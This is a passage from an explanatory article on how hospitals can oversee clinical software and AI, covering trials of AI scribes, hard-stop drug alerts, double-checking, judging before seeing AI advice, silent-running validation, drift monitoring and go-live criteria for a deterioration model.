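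Two randomised trials give more modest results. Paul Lukac of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) led the first, which ran for two months from November 2024. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties were randomly assigned to use Microsoft's DAX, use a rival product called Nabla, or work as usual. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users cut their documentation time by nearly 10% compared with the control group. A physician who spends two hours a day on notes would save about 12 minutes. UCLA Health also reports that both products may reduce burnout and work-related stress, but it gives a time saving only for Nabla.

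The second trial, at UW Health in Wisconsin, gave all participants the software but randomised when they started. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports that the researchers split 66 clinicians into three waves of 22 and surveyed them repeatedly. This stepped-wedge design lets researchers compare clinicians who have the software with those still waiting for it. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation took about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less per day. Clinicians reported feeling less exhausted and less detached from other people, but the rise in professional fulfilment was not statistically significant.

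Physicians in both trials knew whether they had the software. This could bias the surveys, because people who expect a tool to help may report feeling better. Computer logs of time are less prone to this bias.

Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, pooled three studies of note-writing software and found that it was associated with about half the odds of burnout (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86). All three studies compared the same clinicians before and after they began using the software, so the result has the same weakness as the 263-clinician study. The prediction interval, the range in which the effect at a new site would probably lie, runs from 0.06 to 3.82. For a clinic where half the clinicians are burnt out, an odds ratio of 0.47 would bring the rate down to 32%, but the prediction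 interval corresponds to rates from 6% to 79%.

Gong and colleagues rate the evidence for lower workload as moderate and the evidence for lower burnout as low. In the pooled results, clinicians felt less time pressure and needed less effort, but the reductions in mental demand and documentation time were not statistically significant. Most of the studies covered volunteers who adopted the software early, and few followed them for longer than three months.

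The same review found no sign that decision-support software itself reduces workload. It rates the evidence on this question as very low certainty and describes an evaluation of a sepsis model for children in which perceived workload and alert fatigue increased.

### Checking the drafts

A clinician with an AI scribe writes less but has to check its drafts. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation study in primary care, found that documentation fell from 36.3% to 11.2% of the visit. The clinicians spent additional time reviewing and editing the drafts, and visits were not significantly shorter overall.

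Gong and colleagues call this new work "verification burden". None of the 21 studies in their review measured it with a validated questionnaire, so nobody knows how it compares with the effort of writing. It may be tedious in a different way, because the clinician has to look for occasional mistakes in text that reads well. The evidence on automation bias suggests that clinicians will miss some of them.

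The time saved leaves little room for more careful checking. If a clinician in the Wisconsin trial saw 20 patients a day, saving 22 minutes would work out to about 65 seconds per note. Reading each draft for one more minute would use up nearly all of that. Part of the saving could even come from clinicians checking too little, which would look like an improvement in a log of documentation time.

Consultant360 reports no loss of note quality in the Wisconsin trial, but MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* (2026) describes a study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in which humans wrote better notes than AI did. The study's researchers called for vendor-independent tests of note quality before hospitals adopt the software widely.

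An error in a note can also affect later decisions. If a draft says that a patient tolerates penicillin when the patient said the opposite, the next doctor may rely on the note and dismiss a correct allergy warning. A language model that summarises the chart could repeat the error, and a clinician who checked the summary against the note would not catch it, because the two would match.

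## Safeguards that need less attention from the clinician

Checking software's advice takes attention, and clinicians have the least to spare when they are busy or tired. Some safeguards depend less on their attention. Software can block a dangerous order, a second person can check the clinician's work, and a hospital can test a model before anyone relies on it.

### Hard stops

*Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes between soft and hard stops. A soft stop usually lets the clinician continue after acknowledging a warning. A hard stop blocks the order, in some cases until the clinician takes a further step, such as calling a pharmacist. A hard stop can therefore work even if the clinician hasn't read the warning.

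In 2010, Brian Strom and other researchers at the University of Pennsylvania published a randomised trial of a nearly hard stop. It was meant to keep clinicians from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in Pablo Garcia's overdose. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) explains that the researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to one of two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, as was already hospital policy. In the other group, a pop-up blocked the order unless the clinician called the pharmacist or entered that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia.

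The desired response was not to reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians in the hard-stop group gave this response to 57% of 194 alerts. Those in the control group did so on 13.5% of the 148 occasions when an alert would have appeared. The hard-stop group was therefore about half as likely to reorder the drug within that time. The ten-minute limit may favour the pop-up, because a pharmacist's call that changed the order later would not have counted.

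According to Penn Medicine, the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had not received needed treatment on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it preventively. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The board had originally questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group the new alert.

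The researchers found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. But the hard-stop alerts involved only 52 patients, so if the four were among them, about one in 13 had a harmful or potentially harmful delay. The researchers did not count how many bleeds the alert prevented, and Strom and Schinnar think it is unclear whether the benefit outweighed the harm.

The alert's effect was also strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end. Clinicians gave the pneumonia reason for only seven alerts, so abuse of that exception can't explain most of the reordering.

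In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good?*, Strom said that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously". His example of a suitable case was a pregnant woman being prescribed isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. A hard stop makes most sense when an order is wrong for almost every patient and a short delay is safe. A maximum-dose limit would have blocked the order for 39 tablets with little risk of delaying a needed treatment. Even that limit would fail if it depended on a wrong weight in the record. Hospitals also need a quick way to handle exceptions, including at night, and someone has to make sure that a blocked drug isn't forgotten.

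### Required reasons and extra steps

A milder approach is to let the order through after the clinician gives a reason or completes another step. The Pennsylvania team tested this in a second trial, on warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared an alert that required a response with a commercial passive one. Requiring a response brought no improvement, and clinicians in both groups dropped the drug after only about a quarter of alerts.

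When software requires a reason for overriding an alert, clinicians can enter one without thinking about the patient. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined about 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. The most common reason, chosen for 43.3% of them, was "physician approved override", which shows only that a physician made the decision. Clinicians typed their own reason 13,461 times, and 68% of these entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

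Menus of override reasons have the same problem. In the 496 overrides reviewed in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, clinicians chose "other" 98 times but explained it only 18 times. For 43.9% of the overrides they chose "will monitor as recommended", which takes one click and which the software doesn't enforce. Requiring a password adds effort, but prescribers in Leuven still overrode most of the alerts that needed one.

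A longer response to an alert is weak evidence that the clinician considered it more carefully. An alert might work better if it required the clinician to enter something found only in the patient's data, such as the latest potassium result. This design is unproven, and it would make every false alarm take more effort to dismiss.

Some safeguards, such as displaying the patient's photograph in the record, need no response from the clinician. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined 2,558,746 orders for 71,851 patients and found significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when a photograph appeared at the top of the record. In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found that the odds of a likely wrong-patient order at a children's hospital system were 40% lower when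 the record had a photograph.

Neither study randomised which patients had a photograph, so other differences could explain part of the association. For example, patients who arrive in an emergency may be less likely to have one. Photographs also can't reveal a wrong dose for the right patient, and an old picture of a growing child may not help much.

### When a second check is independent

A second check is independent if the second person reaches a conclusion without relying on the first person's answer. The chance that both miss an error is:

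chance that the first person misses it × chance that the second misses an error the first has missed

Suppose two nurses check for errors, one after the other, and the first misses 20% of them. If the second independently misses 20% as well, 4% of errors get past both. If the second trusts the first and misses 80% of the errors the first missed, 16% get past both. The record contains two signatures in either case, so the signatures can't be used to tell whether the second check was independent.

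Knowing that someone else will check can also make both people less careful. If each nurse misses 45% of errors for this reason, about 20% get past both, even when their misses are unrelated. One nurse who missed 20% when working alone would catch about as many.

Independent checks can be very rare. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports on 298 nurses observed giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses independently checked only 36 of them (1.0%). For 92.5%, the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse had shared information that could influence the other, such as the answer to a dose calculation.

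Double-checking had no significant association with errors where policy required it (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). When it was optional, doses that nurses chose to double-check had fewer errors (odds ratio 0.71). Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have chosen to make, but those who choose to check may also be more careful in general. The study found too few independent checks to show much about their effect.

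Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. An older study described in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. If both results applied to the same ward, nurses would spend about 124 hours double-checking for each error they prevented. This rough estimate combines two very different studies, but it suggests reserving double-checks for drugs where a mistake could be fatal.

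Better research might show a larger benefit from independent checks. A systematic review summarised in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found that most comparative studies didn't define independent checking or examine whether nurses did it. Second checks also tend to fail under the same conditions as first ones. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, high workload and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles to double-checking.

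A pharmacist's review can be more independent because the pharmacist has different training and looks at the order at another time. But a pharmacist who assumes that the doctor must have had a reason for the order is no longer checking independently. For a high-risk dose, the second person should calculate the dose from the patient's weight before hearing the first person's answer.

### Judging before seeing the advice

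Clinicians can protect their independence from software by committing to a judgement before they see its advice. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Anchoring may be worse when clinicians are rushed. In the pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* found that the AI's estimate influenced experts' final estimates more under time pressure.

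*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of having clinicians make their own judgement before they see an AI's advice. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions with the image, while eight had to record their own first.

| Measure | Advice shown first | Judgement first |
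|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, all findings | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right, clearer findings | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, clearer findings | 62% | 66% |

Judging first made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. If the differences in the last two rows are real, judging first would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong about more than a third of the findings. This calculation treats every error as equally serious. The differences are uncertain because the groups were small, but they show why changing the order alone doesn't solve the problem.

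Radiologists who judged an image before seeing the AI's answer changed their own answer in only 5% of the cases in which they disagreed with the AI. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They may have stopped thinking about a case once they had recorded an answer. But both groups averaged about three minutes per image, so judging first took no longer overall.

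A trial of a language model found no clear advantage in having physicians judge a case before seeing the model's analysis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues asked 70 physicians to work through written cases with a customised version of OpenAI's GPT-4, an older model. Physicians who answered first scored 75% using conventional resources and 82% after seeing the analysis. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, and the difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance. For the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the analysis first did 8.9 percentage points better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

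The trial did not plant errors in the advice, so it doesn't show how well either order protects against them. It did suggest that physicians' answers influenced the model's second opinion, even though the model had instructions to disregard them. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system, and in a sample of these cases, the model's own list contained all three of their diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. The software should therefore produce its analysis before it receives the clinician's, even if the clinician sees that analysis later.

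The clearest test with planted errors involved trainee teachers rather than clinicians. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave participants six correct and six misleading recommendations about classroom problems. When the advice was misleading, participants who made their own judgment before seeing it had 1.91 times the odds of a correct final answer (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59). If 40% of answers were correct when people saw the advice first, 56% would be correct when they judged first. When the advice was correct, those who judged first did slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance.

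Software could also show advice only when it contradicts the user's judgement. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found in an experiment that people who saw advice this way followed it less than people who saw it every time. They kept 84% of their correct answers when wrong advice contradicted them, but also kept 41% of their wrong answers when correct advice contradicted them. The two groups' overall performance did not differ significantly. In a hospital, this design would at least reduce interruptions.

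Having clinicians make their own judgement before they see the software's advice is most useful where the software's errors are dangerous and the clinician would have to make a judgement anyway, as in reading a scan. It is less suitable where the software is much more accurate than the clinician. None of these trials tested it on clinicians at the end of a long shift, when they might enter a careless first answer just to see the advice.

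### Testing and monitoring the software

Hospitals can catch some errors before clinicians have to. In silent running, also called shadow mode, a model makes predictions about current patients, but nobody treating them sees the results. The hospital then compares the predictions with what happened. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted length of stay for 1,052 admissions at Great Ormond Street, a London children's hospital, and ran silently for six months. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a similar trial in the National Health Service, whose results were used to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety case.

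Silent running measures accuracy more fairly than a test with live alerts, because the predictions can't change the treatment. It is also a form of local validation, meaning a test on the hospital's own patients, equipment and records. A vendor's predictive value from another hospital can't replace this test. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) argues for such local evaluation.

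A good silent trial examines more than average accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends also checking for missing data, delays, differences in results between patient groups, and calibration (whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time). *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer reported checking the model's outputs against what was true of the patients. There are no formal guidelines for silent trials, which the review's corresponding author calls "concerning" in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

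Silent running can't show how clinicians will respond to the alerts. A model that performs well when run silently may still overload clinicians, so the hospital needs a small live trial before a full launch.

Accuracy can also change after launch. Drift is a gradual change in a model's performance, for example when the hospital starts to treat different patients or buys a new laboratory analyser. A malfunction is often more sudden. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one alert that appeared if doctors started reviewing home medicines before pharmacists had finished their part. Another was meant to identify patients with suicidal thoughts but relied on old entries in the problem list instead of the reason for admission.

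Clinicians complain about alerts that appear too often, but they may not notice when one stops appearing. In 2016, Adam Wright and other researchers described a Boston hospital's reminder to test thyroid function in patients taking the heart drug amiodarone. The reminder stopped working after someone changed the drug's internal code in another system. A hospital can catch failures like this by tracking the number of alerts each week and investigating sudden falls as well as rises.

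Monitoring predictive value is harder once alerts are in use. If a nurse responds to a correct alert and prevents an emergency, the alert may look like a false alarm in the data. Reviewers must therefore judge whether the danger was present when the alert appeared, not only whether the patient later got worse.

Someone on every shift should have the authority to switch the model off without waiting for a committee. Staff also need to know when it is off. A model that is off looks the same as a working model that has found no danger, so clinicians may still assume that no alert means no danger. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many papers that recommend clear ownership and plans for retiring models, but little direct evidence of how organisations do this in practice.

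### Measuring the clinician's check

A hospital also needs to know how often clinicians catch the software's errors, because that determines how many errors reach patients. The simplest way to find out is to review a random sample of alerts, including some that clinicians accepted. Suppose clinicians override 900 of 1,000 alerts and accept the other 100. Reviewers examine 100 of the overrides and all 100 acceptances, and judge 5 of those overrides and 20 of the acceptances wrong.

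| Illustrative result | Useful alerts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician accepted | 80 | 20 |
| Clinician overrode | 45 | 855 |

Clinicians in this example acted on 64% of useful alerts and rejected 98% of false alarms. The 64% figure is imprecise because it depends on only five wrong overrides in the sample. Clinicians could have overridden from about 20 to 100 useful alerts, so the share they acted on could be from 44% to 81%. Reviewing more overrides would narrow that range. Reviewers should also examine some patients who had no alert, because reviewing alerts alone can't reveal dangers that both the software and the clinician missed. Repeating these reviews could also supply the baseline for the measure of alert fatigue that Ray and colleagues propose.

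Small samples are a poor basis for judging individual clinicians. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reviewed eight alerts for each of 62 clinicians and found that 37 had wrongly overridden three or more. But a clinician who wrongly overrode three of eight could have a true rate of wrong overrides anywhere from about 14% to 69%.

Reviews are slow, so a hospital can also count how many alerts each clinician has received in the past 90 days. Physicians in Los Angeles with the highest counts were the least likely to respond to the depression alert. The count is automatic and identifies the clinicians whose alerts need attention first, though it can't show whether a particular clinician has stopped reading them. Computer logs can also reveal errors that clinicians notice and correct themselves. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector,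 Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build measures of these errors from orders that a clinician cancels and then enters again.

Planted test cases measure detection directly, because the hospital knows the right answer. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If the screener reports the weapon, the machine reveals that it was a test, and supervisors can calculate the share that screeners catch. Evans and colleagues did something similar in Boston when they inserted 100 mammograms into normal screening. For drug orders, a pharmacy could add a faulty recommendation for an invented patient to its queue, provided that nobody can dispense the drug. The patient has to be invented because giving wrong advice about a real one would be unacceptable.

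If staff catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 48% to 85%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to 60% to 78%. The result applies only to the kinds of error planted. Tests also make errors more common, which may keep staff more alert but also make the measured rate higher than it would be without the tests. The hospital should tell staff about the tests and report the results by department, since people who fear punishment may concentrate on spotting the tests.

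### Deciding whether a model may go live

Suppose a hospital is considering a model that warns the night doctor about ward patients who are getting worse. The numbers here are illustrative. The hospital runs the model silently for 100 night shifts, during which 180 patients deteriorate. Checking an alert takes eight minutes, and the doctor has about 40 minutes a night for this work. A specialist nurse who covers several wards could provide 120 minutes, but only by giving up other duties.

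| Option | Alerts per shift | Predictive value | Deteriorating patients flagged | Checking time per shift | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, night doctor | 12 | 12% | 80% | 96 min | 40 min |
| High threshold, night doctor | 4 | 25% | 56% | 32 min | 40 min |
| Low threshold, specialist nurse | 12 | 12% | 80% | 96 min | 120 min |

The low threshold flags more patients who are deteriorating, but the doctor has time to check only five of the 12 alerts. If the doctor can't tell which alerts are correct, those five will include an average of 0.6 patients who are deteriorating. With the high threshold, the doctor can usually check all four alerts and find one such patient. If alerts arrive independently, there will still be more than five, too many to check, on about one night in five.

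The hospital should also ask how many of these patients the staff would have found anyway. Reviewers read the charts for the 100 correct alerts at the high threshold and find that staff had already acted in 40 cases. The doctor would therefore spend about 53 hours over 100 shifts to find 60 patients earlier, or 53 minutes for each one. That seems worthwhile if earlier treatment helps them, but silent running can't show whether it does.

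The specialist nurse would find more patients, but the hospital decides that it can't spare 96 minutes every night. It approves the high threshold for a trial on two wards, with the night doctor responding to alerts from both. Before the launch, it agrees to suspend the model if any of the following happens:

- The average exceeds five alerts a shift over any seven nights, because the doctor no longer has time to check them.
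- Fewer than 15 of the first 100 alerts are correct.
- The doctor acts within 30 minutes on fewer than half of the first 25 correct alerts.
- More than 10% of patients have missing data that the model needs, or an alert contributes to serious harm.

The second limit allows for chance. The model has less than a 1% chance of failing this test if its true predictive value is still 25%, and about a 78% chance if the value has fallen to 12%. At four alerts a shift, the hospital will have the result after about 25 nights. The night manager can switch the model off at once for any of these reasons, and staff then see an on-screen notice to return to their usual checks.

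These limits wouldn't reveal that the model had started to miss more patients, so reviewers also examine every unplanned transfer to intensive care that happened without an alert. They expect to find some, because the high threshold missed 44% of deteriorating patients in the silent trial. If the share of missed patients rises well above that, the hospital suspends the model, even if the doctor is satisfied with the alerts.
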